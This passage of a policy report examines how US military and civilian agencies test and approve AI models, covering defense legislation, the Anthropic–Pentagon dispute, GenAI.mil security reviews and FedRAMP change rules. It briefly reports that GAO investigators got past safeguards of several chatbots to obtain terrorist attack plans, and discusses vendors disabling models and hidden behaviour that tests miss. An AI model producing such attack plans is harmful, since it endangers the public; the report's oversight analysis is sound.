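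*Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Armed Services Committee's version of the fiscal 2027 defense act, would limit the automatic exemption to programs on the software acquisition pathway. AI software on that pathway would remain exempt. A fighter jet would no longer qualify merely because it contains software, although the Secretary could still designate it. Another section would limit certain funds until the department reported on its use of the pathway and revised it.

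On December 8, 2026, the House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which House and Senate negotiators had agreed on. The text includes a section on the alternative pathway with the same title as the Senate committee's proposal, and another on DOT&E's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. The second section appears to respond to the reorganization, which eliminated the office's senior deputy director posts, and to the dispute over publication.

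The act was not yet law when the committee released it. Smith (2026) reported in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the House Rules Committee planned to take it up the next day, while the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a bill to keep the government funded.

### Speed and waivers in the January 2026 AI strategy

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 9, 2026, applies the preference for speed to AI. Under the strategy, the CDAO must arrange with vendors for the newest models to reach military users within 30 days of public release, and this is a main criterion for buying models. AI contracts must also include terms allowing "any lawful use." The strategy lists testing and certification among the processes that can block rapid fielding, and it creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not found in statute.

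Thirty days is enough time to run automated tests and check a model's security settings, but very little time to plan a realistic exercise, find a unit to take part, analyze the results and fix any problems. The department could prepare standard exercises in advance and rerun them for every new model, but someone would have to fund the preparation before the model existed.

The board cannot waive section 4171 or the data access that section 218 gives DOT&E, because statute requires both. It could waive testing rules that exist only in department instructions. Those rules matter most on the middle-tier and software pathways, where section 4171 does not apply. A waiver can be sensible, for example when a rule requires a software program to file paperwork for a factory it does not have. But because the board's purpose is to remove barriers, it is more likely to notice the burden of a test than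 the failure the test might have prevented.

The strategy states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". That may be true in a war against an enemy with better AI, but it is a less convincing reason to rush an assistant for travel claims or personnel records, where a few more weeks of testing would do the military little harm.

### When the weapon's function triggers the review

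Autonomous weapons face a separate check under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Coverage does not depend on cost, contract type or acquisition pathway, so a cheap drone from a rapid fielding program can need the same review as an expensive missile.

Senior officials review such a weapon twice, unless an exception applies. Before formal development begins, it needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, it needs approval again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment taking the place of the under secretary for research and engineering. They consider whether commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgment over the use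 of force, whether realistic tests show that the weapon works as intended, and whether lawyers have reviewed it.

These officials can stop deployment, which the Director of testing cannot. But their review provides weaker independent evidence than a DOT&E report, because they do no testing and depend on evidence from the program and the service's testers. They are senior to the project team and separate from it, but one of them runs the department's acquisition system and may want the weapon fielded quickly.

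The department first issued the directive in 2012 and released the current version in January 2023. OpenAI's agreement for classified work cited that version in February 2026. Because the directive is a policy, the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the review, including some defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected, are generally exempt too. These exemptions limit the directive's effect on frontier models. A model that controlled a drone and chose its targets would trigger the review, but an assistant that proposed hundreds of targets an hour to an officer would not, as long as the officer approved each one, even after looking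 for only a few seconds.

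## Claude on classified networks through a contractor's system

The US military used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to propose targets during the 2026 campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites. Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System, software from the contractor Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders plan operations. Anthropic supplied the model for Maven through Palantir and also had its own agreement with the Pentagon.

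### Two agreements between the user and the developer

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners.

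Palantir acted as an integrator, a company that builds other firms' products into its own system. The government had a contract with Palantir for Maven, and Palantir had a separate commercial agreement with Anthropic for Claude. Tillipman points out that a developer's direct agreement with the government may not determine how the military uses its model through an integrator. Even if Anthropic's 2025 prototype agreement with the Pentagon had included a strict testing clause, that clause might not have covered the copy of Claude in Maven.

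Anthropic's limits on use applied to the military through its partners, which had agreed to its usage policy. By January 2026 the policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the software could not block a request. The company would probably have learned of a violation only if a user, a partner or a journalist revealed it.

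### Who tested the model, and what a test of Maven would show

The court order describes in unusual detail how Claude was tested for classified use. Its account comes from Anthropic's own declaration, which the government did not rebut. Before the Pentagon approved each new Claude model, its staff and outside cloud providers ran security tests and "independent evaluations". They gave the model prompts that imitated real tasks, then compared its answers with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic did not run or supervise the evaluations, though it responded to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

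The evaluations were independent of Anthropic, but perhaps not of everyone with an interest in the result. A cloud provider earns money by hosting the model, and the order does not identify the Pentagon office that took part. If that office was also responsible for deploying Claude, it was in effect testing its own purchase. The court's description of the evaluations also mentions no law requiring them, so the Pentagon may have been free to shorten them.

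The Pentagon had the most power to demand a test because it could refuse to approve a model. Palantir could test Claude inside its own product and, as a customer, could ask Anthropic for more information. Anthropic could test Claude before handing it over but could not observe how it performed on classified work. The Pentagon's director of testing would have had a role only if that office oversaw Maven.

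A test of Maven as a whole would test Claude only on the requests that Maven sends to it. If Maven proposed a strike on a depot that the enemy had abandoned weeks earlier, the cause could be old imagery, a fault in Palantir's software or Claude's misreading of a report. Commanders would learn from the system test that the proposal was bad, which is what they most need to know. To find the cause, testers would have to give Claude the same information outside Maven and examine its answer.

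The Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven in 2026 because of a dispute over permitted use, so any test of the system with Claude became outdated.

### The "any lawful use" clause

In its AI strategy of January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (by July 8). The strategy also requires models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Under such a clause, the law still limits how the military can use a model, but the vendor cannot add its own prohibitions.

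The clause does not address whether the model is good enough for a particular lawful use. A military lawyer may correctly conclude that the law permits AI to help select targets, even if a given model selects them badly. The strategy does require one kind of model evaluation. It gives the CDAO 90 days to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity" and makes them a main criterion for purchases. These benchmarks are meant to show whether ideological tuning interferes with truthful answers, so a model could do well on them and still misidentify a vehicle.

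Anthropic and the Pentagon had begun arguing about this before the strategy appeared. In fall 2025, they discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. According to the California court, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company did not consider Claude safe for either use, based on Claude's training and testing. Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that surveillance with it might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Independent testers could have checked the reliability claim, but they could not have decided how much surveillance a democracy should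 allow. Anthropic also objected that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible.

### From an ultimatum to exclusion

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. Hegseth also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without its restrictions.

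Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal determination followed on March 3. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

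The department's main justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation, and objected that the company had questioned a contractor's use of it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says that media reports in the court record linked this dispute to the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

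The Pentagon had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, which led to two lawsuits with opposite results. In California, the company challenged the designation under section 3252 of Title 10, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders. It won a preliminary injunction on March 26, which the government appealed, as Anthropic (2026) notes in a brief for the other case. On August 27 the district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had not given it a proper chance to respond. The court also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary. It added that the Pentagon could still choose another vendor.

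The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress assigned challenges under that law to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The court refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it 2–1 on September 25. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that the law covers a vendor that "manipulates" a product's operation, even for good reasons. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law requires deceptive or subversive conduct and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions.

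Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The designation under the 2018 law remained in force in the meantime.

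### Could testing have replaced the exclusion?

Under both laws, the judges considered whether the Pentagon could have reduced the risk less drastically. One obvious option was to test each new version of Claude, which the Pentagon already did. The California court noted that the government had not discussed these tests in its record or explained why they would miss hidden biases or a decline in performance.

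The D.C. Circuit majority was more sympathetic to the government. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using models "trapped in amber". The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make a clean break rather than investigate every use of Claude by every major contractor.

Testing would have addressed much of this concern. The Pentagon could have kept the old version until the new one passed, and Anthropic could not alter either after deployment. Testers cannot rule out hidden behavior that appears only in situations they did not try, so a buyer that suspected sabotage might still refuse the product. But a buyer that thinks testing is inadequate for Claude should have the same worry about its replacements. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than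 any other "black box" model.

At the D.C. Circuit hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the Pentagon's concern was that "the model is unpredictable". The government's lawyer instead suggested that the main issue was trust in Anthropic, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Distrust of one company can justify changing suppliers, but if the Pentagon is concerned about unpredictability, it has reason to test every supplier's model.

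By September, about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models, according to an estimate from Michael quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Michael said the Maven work had moved "months ago" and expected the rest to follow by the end of September.

Michael added that Maven users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. These observations come from an official who helped bring about the switch, and they do not show whether the new models propose fewer wrong targets.

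### OpenAI's terms and the May agreements

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on February 27, the same day as the Anthropic announcement. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes some of the terms. The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes", but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI announced additional language on March 2 against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

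OpenAI also keeps more technical control than Anthropic had. Its models stay in the cloud rather than running on drones or other equipment in the field. The company runs its own "safety stack", which includes classifiers that can flag prohibited requests. OpenAI employees with security clearances assist the government.

OpenAI says this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that the military respects the company's limits. Here the vendor checks the customer's conduct, which is not an independent evaluation of the model. Most of the published terms in the dispute also concern what the military may do with a model.

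| Published term | What it concerns | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" in the January strategy | Permitted use | The department, which interprets the law |
| Anthropic's two prohibitions | Permitted use | Anthropic and its partners, by contract only |
| OpenAI's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons | Permitted use | The department interprets the laws cited, and OpenAI monitors use |
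| OpenAI's cloud-only deployment, safeguards and cleared staff | Technical control over use | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's reference to Directive 3000.09 | Testing before deployment | The department, with no outside tester named |

The last row is the only published term about testing. It cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and calls for "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, in realistic environments. It could cover a targeting tool that leaves the final choice to an officer, but it would not cover an assistant that drafts intelligence summaries. The published language does not require the testers to be independent or give anyone outside the department a right to see their results.

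Eight companies made agreements for classified networks in May 2026, about two months before the deadline for adding "any lawful use" language, so the department presumably sought that language from all of them. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake even apart from the dispute, because that model might have fallen behind its competitors.

Having several suppliers also makes it harder for any one of them to disrupt operations by withdrawing. But a system that can switch among four models needs more testing, because each model may fail differently.

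### Vendors, elected officials and public rules

Tillipman argues that these agreements are a poor substitute for law, even when their terms look strict. OpenAI's limit on surveillance applies "consistent with applicable laws" and prohibits only intentional surveillance. The government will usually interpret those words first. A contractor that disagrees may wait months or years for a decision, and the usual remedy in a federal contract dispute is money, which does not undo surveillance that has already happened.

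A vendor can also threaten to leave, but Tillipman notes that this does nothing about misuse that has already happened. Leaving may not be possible during a war. The Washington Post reported that if Anthropic withdrew Claude, the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

Technical safeguards could stop a prohibited request immediately. Tillipman considers them potentially the most meaningful protection in OpenAI's agreement, but sees a conflict with the January strategy. If OpenAI's software blocks a lawful request, it is unclear whether the company's control of its safeguards overrides the Pentagon's right to all lawful uses.

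The department replies that a company should not have this power at all. In announcing the designation, Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations and said that the President and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide how the armed forces act. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) makes the more practical argument that commanders cannot be sure an essential system will be available if its supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

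This is a strong objection to letting each vendor write its own rules of war. Voters cannot remove Amodei or OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and eight companies could impose eight different sets of limits. The objection is weaker against Tillipman, who wants Congress and the courts to settle these questions, because members of Congress are elected too and a statute would bind the department whichever company supplied the model.

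The reply also does not justify weaker testing. An elected government can decide that a use is lawful and desirable, but it still needs evidence that the model can do the job. A vendor could accept every lawful use and ask only for an independent test before the most dangerous ones. A vendor might hesitate to insist on that test, however. Henderson warned in dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own.

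### Which review rules still apply

Until June 2026, the main government-wide policy was the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, known as NSM-25, which President Biden issued in October 2024. A companion framework prohibited some uses of AI in national security systems and set minimum practices for managing the risks of other uses.

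President Trump replaced that policy on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The memorandum does not name the 2024 framework, but that phrase almost certainly covers it, so agencies can no longer treat it as binding.

NSPM-11 requires "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing and evaluation, but does not require independent testers or give them power to stop deployment. It left the details to later documents:

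- A new policy for governing AI in national security systems was due by September 3. It should follow the rules for civilian agencies as far as is appropriate.
- The Pentagon had the same deadline to update Directive 3000.09.
- Standard testing methods were due for White House review by October 3, with publication only "where appropriate".

OpenAI says its contract preserves the surveillance and weapons policies in force when it signed, even if the government later changes them. If the directive's update weakened the testing rules, OpenAI could argue that the January 2023 version still governed its models. Other vendors might have no such protection, so two models in the same system could be under different testing rules. Tillipman cautions that the public cannot judge how this protection works without the full agreement.

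NSPM-11 may conflict with another of OpenAI's terms. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its safeguards and can update its classifiers. An update that blocked more requests might count as a material modification.

Regardless of either presidential memorandum, the computer systems that run AI still need security authorization, and section 4171 still requires operational testing for the weapon programs it covers. Maven would probably not need the senior review for autonomous weapons as long as people select the targets it proposes. Independent evaluation of a model inside such a system therefore depends mainly on what the Pentagon chooses to require before it approves the model.

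## GenAI.mil: security approval of cloud AI services

For unclassified work, the Pentagon approves commercial AI services mainly through security authorization. On December 9, 2025, it opened GenAI.mil, a web portal for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini for Government was the first product available, and versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it on August 31, 2026. All three went through a security review that can keep a product off the portal, but it does not establish whether a model's answers are correct.

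### From launch to two million users

At the launch, Emil Michael promised that three million people would have "AI on their desktop" by the end of the week (DefenseScoop, 2025). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told everyone in the department to log in and make the tool part of their daily work. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) describes an Army office where staff saw the pop-up announcement and wondered if someone had hacked their computers.

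GenAI.mil grew from 80,000 users to 1.5 million within six months, according to The Next Web (*The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). In September, Graham (2026) reported more than 2 million users in one week (*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). Early users told DefenseScoop that they or their colleagues had used it to draft award packages, performance reviews, training plans and standard operating procedures.

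*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all three products have clearance for Impact Level 5 (IL5), the highest level for sensitive but unclassified data. The department had also planned to offer Claude, but dropped it after the dispute with Anthropic.

OpenAI had expected ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*), but it arrived about eight weeks later. The launch followed months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*), though that testing may not have caused the delay.

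### How a cloud service gets approved

A company that wants to host defense data in its cloud normally goes through five steps. *DoD Cloud Computing Security Requirements*, a guide from the cloud assessment firm Schellman, outlines most of them.

1. The provider puts in place the security controls that FedRAMP, the government's shared program for authorizing cloud services, requires. The list grows longer as the data become more sensitive.
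2. An outside assessor tests the controls and tries to break into the service. The assessor's report includes the raw results of software scans and a table of the remaining risks.
3. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the Pentagon's information technology, reviews the package. If satisfied, it grants a provisional authorization at one of four impact levels.
4. The office that wants to use the service obtains its own authorization. A senior "authorizing official" decides which impact level the data need and accepts the remaining risk on the department's behalf.
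5. The assessor returns each year for a smaller assessment.

IL5 adds defense requirements to FedRAMP's "High" controls, according to Microsoft's customer guidance. Google Cloud (2025) announced that Gemini for Government had both FedRAMP High and IL5 approval when the portal opened.

This check is independent because the assessor did not build the product and DISA is separate from the CDAO, which selected Gemini for the portal. Its main weakness is that the provider usually chooses and pays the assessor, which Brundage and colleagues warn about. DISA's own review partly offsets this weakness.

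The check is also hard to avoid. According to Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG*, any cloud provider that hosts the department's information must have a provisional authorization. The requirement depends on the data rather than the price or type of contract, so a $2 million prototype needs the same authorization as a billion-dollar program if it puts the same data in a company's cloud.

### What the review leaves out

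A provisional authorization concerns a service's "security posture", according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 5 (IL5)*. Reviewers might test model behavior that affects security, for example by trying to make a chatbot reveal another user's files. But the process does not require them to measure how often the model invents a regulation, which requests it refuses or whether it could help someone build a weapon.

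A security review can miss problems with accuracy, as Gemini's launch on GenAI.mil shows. A defense official told DefenseScoop that the product appeared to draw on stored copies of web pages by default, which the official called "catastrophic for accuracy" in work that needs verifiable sources. Users could turn the feature off, but the official said most would not know to look for the setting. The service could keep every file secure and still give a logistics officer an outdated rule from an old web page. An operational test with ordinary staff might have found the problem, because they would presumably have left the default setting on.

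The department instead relies on users to catch errors. In an article about the launch, the Department of War says the tool reminds people to double-check everything it produces. The article also points beginners to online training, although DefenseScoop's sources said they had received no formal training or comprehensive guide.

In early 2024, FedRAMP published a draft plan to prioritize some AI services for review, with benchmarks for their technical performance (National Law Review, 2024). The priority criteria it adopted in August 2025 include no similar benchmarks. Coalfire's *Your Express Lane to FedRAMP Authorization for AI Services* lists them as business features such as single sign-on, protection of agency data, agency demand and readiness for review.

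### When the model changes after approval

Vendors change their cloud services constantly. FedRAMP used to require approval before a vendor made a significant change. National Law Review's *FedRAMP 20x* (2025) describes a draft standard that replaced approval with notification. The current version, FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), sorts changes into four types.

| Type of change | Example | What the provider must do |
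|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Normal fixes and improvements in a regular development cycle | Nothing; FedRAMP discourages formal notices |
| Adaptive | Adding models to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services | Notify customers within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Adding an AI capability that handles federal data in a new way | Notify customers at least 30 business days before starting, with final plans at least 10 business days before |
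| Certification class change | Moving the whole service to a different security class | Undergo a new assessment |

The provider decides which type applies and keeps records that FedRAMP can inspect. Providers seeking their first approval under FedRAMP's newer process have had to follow these rules since July 2026. Providers with existing approvals must adopt them during 2027, but the 2025 version of FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications* also lets providers make most significant changes without advance approval.

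**The vendor replaces a model with a newer version.** The rules do not mention replacement, but their closest example is adding a model to an approved service. By that example, replacement would be an adaptive change, so the agency would learn of it afterwards and nobody outside the vendor would have to review it first. The vendor might class a small update as routine and send no notice. After an adaptive change, the vendor has to verify that existing functions still work and that the configuration is secure, but it could probably do so without checking whether the new model makes more factual mistakes than the old one.

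**A cloud platform adds another company's model.** If the new model runs inside the approved service and sends no federal data elsewhere, the change is adaptive. If the platform has to pass data to a new outside service, the change is transformative and customers get advance warning. In that case, FedRAMP says the provider "should" hire an outside assessor to review any security decisions that need human judgment, but does not require it.

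ChatGPT and Grok reached GenAI.mil as new products, each with its own IL5 clearance. If Google had offered a rival's model within its authorized service, it might only have had to send a notice afterwards. The same model can therefore get a full security review or none, depending on which company's platform hosts it.

**An office calls a model through the platform's API.** The provider has changed nothing, so FedRAMP's notification rules do not apply. The office can rely on the existing approval of the hosted service, but it needs authorization for the software it builds. If that software is already authorized, the authorizing official must judge whether the new connection adds enough risk to require another review. The office must also connect to the right version of the service. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, requests must go to a special government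 address to be compliant. None of these steps tests whether the model can do the office's task, such as sorting maintenance reports by urgency.

An authorized product can also gain new abilities. In March 2026, Google added Agent Designer to Gemini on GenAI.mil, which lets staff with little or no programming skill build AI agents by describing what they want (Kelly, 2026). Under the current rules, such a feature would be classed as transformative if it used federal data in a new way and probably as adaptive if it did not. But an agent that carries out several steps can fail in ways that a chatbot cannot, even if both handle the same data.

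FedRAMP dropped prior approval for the sensible reason that no single agency should be able to block an improvement to a service that many agencies share. Slow approval can also leave known security flaws in place. The Pentagon can still negotiate stricter terms, because FedRAMP's standard does not override agreements between an agency and a provider. For example, it could require a vendor to keep the old model available until the department had tested the new one. But this would slow delivery, and the January 2026 strategy calls for new models within 30 days of release.

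### Faster approval under 20x and Project Gatekeeper

Under FedRAMP's older process, Rev5, a provider documented its security controls at length. Under the newer process, 20x, FedRAMP sets outcomes and asks providers to prove continuously that they meet them, according to *A Guide for Certified Cloud Service Providers CSPs Rev5 to FedRAMP 20x* (2026) by Aprio, another assessor. Each provider designs its own method of proof. Continuous evidence suits a service that changes every week better than a long document does, but it still covers only security.

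In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA) announced that AI services would receive priority under 20x. GSA manages FedRAMP and has arranged low-price chatbot deals for civilian agencies. The policy covered conversational AI for routine use by federal workers, provided the vendor could meet the pilot requirements within two months (GSA, 2025). FedRAMP put ChatGPT Enterprise first on its list and offered prioritized providers extra help before and after authorization.

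OpenAI (2026) announced in April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API had received 20x authorization at the "Moderate" level. This did not by itself qualify ChatGPT for GenAI.mil, because IL5 has additional requirements. Knox Systems' *FedRAMP AI Prioritization* says that priority changes a provider's place in the queue but not its security obligations. If so, the policy brings AI into government sooner without weakening the security check, but leaves less time for other kinds of testing.

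The Army is trying to shorten the wait further. On October 23, 2026, it launched Project Gatekeeper, which automates much of the work behind an authorization to operate. A vendor uploads code to an isolated Army environment and gets results in near real time instead of waiting months. Vendors can do this before they have a contract or have even entered a competition.

Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, wants companies to receive a "green check mark" within minutes (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*). David Wright, an Army software official, said the aim was to make the process more accessible, not to lower the security requirements.

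Automated checks can find an outdated software library or a password left in the code. They would be much less useful for judging a frontier model, because its mistakes come mostly from billions of learned numerical values rather than from code that a scanner can read. A chat application could earn the green check mark even if its model gives dangerous maintenance advice.

The Army also plans to use frontier models inside Gatekeeper to strengthen its security tools and help decide which flaws to fix first. Because the models would then be part of the checking process, the Army would need to know how often they miss a serious flaw. It could measure this by planting known flaws in sample code and counting how many the models miss.

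### Who else reviews the models?

Officials told GAO that the task of the CDAO's Responsible AI Division was to build trust through "rigorous assessment, test and evaluation, and monitoring", while removing policy and regulatory barriers (*Artificial Intelligence*, GAO-27-107837, October 2026). The division belongs to the office that chose Gemini for GenAI.mil, so its tests would not count as independent, but they could still reveal problems that a security review would miss.

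By February 2026, the division responsible for this work had filled three of its ten authorized posts. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of GAO's findings, says the CDAO was unlikely to fill the vacancies during its restructuring. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI remained incomplete in April.

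The department also has a Responsible AI Working Council, where its components are supposed to share solutions. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which CDAO officials blamed on other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Officials from four components told GAO that they had run into problems during those months that working together could have helped solve. The council has resumed meeting, but it still has no charter, and GAO warned that it could stop meeting again. The department agreed to write a charter and address the staff shortage.

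GAO also asked ten components about one AI project each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four said none of their project's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output. An Air Force respondent complained that companies disclosed too little about their proprietary models. The ten projects are not a representative sample of the 378 that the department had reported by February, and the survey did not test GenAI.mil. But the results suggest the military services cannot be counted on to fill the gap left by the CDAO.

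The public has almost no evidence about how well the portal's models perform. In June 2026, The Next Web noted that the Pentagon had not disclosed error rates, accuracy figures or any internal assessment of the models' answers. The Pentagon may have tested the models and kept the results private.

GAO investigators tested the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and were still able to develop detailed plans for terrorist attacks, as Dille (2026) reported in November in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*. The versions on GenAI.mil may have different safeguards, so this result does not show how they would respond. But IL5 clearance should not reassure anyone about dangerous capabilities, because a service that protects a user's data can still help that user plan an attack.

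The CDAO has examined the behavior of language models before. In a pilot reported in January 2025, it had outsiders probe models for use in military medicine, and the exercise exposed biases that could affect care (DefenseScoop, 2025). A similar exercise for GenAI.mil could have specialists grade the models' answers on common tasks in their fields, such as summarizing a regulation or drafting a risk assessment.

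### The case for one shared approval

Without a shared approval, hundreds of offices might each review the same chatbot. Most would have fewer security experts than DISA, and some would probably copy another office's paperwork. One thorough review costs less and gives small offices protection they could not arrange themselves.

The portal also gives staff an alternative to public chatbots. DefenseScoop's sources said some personnel had used commercial versions for administrative work before GenAI.mil existed, and one official worried that military data had leaked to the companies. A ban would have been hard to enforce once people had found the tools useful. GenAI.mil accepts "controlled unclassified information", a category of sensitive material that does not belong in a public chatbot. For data security, an assistant on an approved network is probably better than one outside it, even if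 it is much less capable.

Supporters can add that most of the work is low-risk. A supervisor who reads a job description before posting it will probably notice a mistake. But the portal does not limit people to such tasks, and in its first weeks troops were asking whether they should use it for rifle-range risk assessments or weather analysis for drone flights. If two million people each relied on one answer a week, even a 1 percent rate of serious mistakes would mean 20,000 of them a week across the department.

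The strongest argument for sharing a security review applies equally to testing accuracy. If DISA can review a service once for everyone, another office could test the service's model once on common military tasks and publish the results inside the department. Individual offices would still need to test unusual or dangerous uses, but they could build on the shared results. To keep those results current, the testers would need notice before a vendor changed the model, rather than up to ten business days afterwards.

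## Commercial purchase of chatbots by US civilian agencies

Civilian agencies can buy most of the leading chatbots as ordinary commercial products. In August and September 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, arranged for agencies to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for $1 or less. The rules for commercial purchases leave most testing to the seller. Newer AI policies call for more documents from vendors and give the government the right to run tests, but they do not require independent testing.

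### From a dollar a year to paying for use

On August 5, 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA) announced that it had added ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of products from approved vendors at agreed prices. Within weeks, vendors offered steep discounts under OneGov, a program in which GSA bargains for the government as a single customer. OpenAI described the price of ChatGPT as "essentially no cost" in *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025).

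| Product | Original offer | Terms in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency for a year | 50% off usage until December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 per agency for up to a year | 40% off usage until January 2029 |
| Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| Grok | $0.42 per agency for 18 months | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |

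The current terms come from GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list on which the agency has replaced "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence".

By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which made the tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. On February 27, the day President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, GSA removed Claude from the catalog, and a GSA official said Anthropic's OneGov deal was over (Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026)). GSA restored Claude after a federal court in California paused Trump's order in March.

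The $1 offers for ChatGPT and Claude were due to end on September 30, 2026. OpenAI agreed to a 27-month replacement deal, while Anthropic extended its $1 price by a month (Robles, 2026, *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month*). Anthropic announced its new terms on October 27 (Anthropic, 2026, *Expanding our partnership with GSA*). Both companies now charge by the token, a short piece of text, with no minimum spend.

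### What the commercial rules leave to the seller

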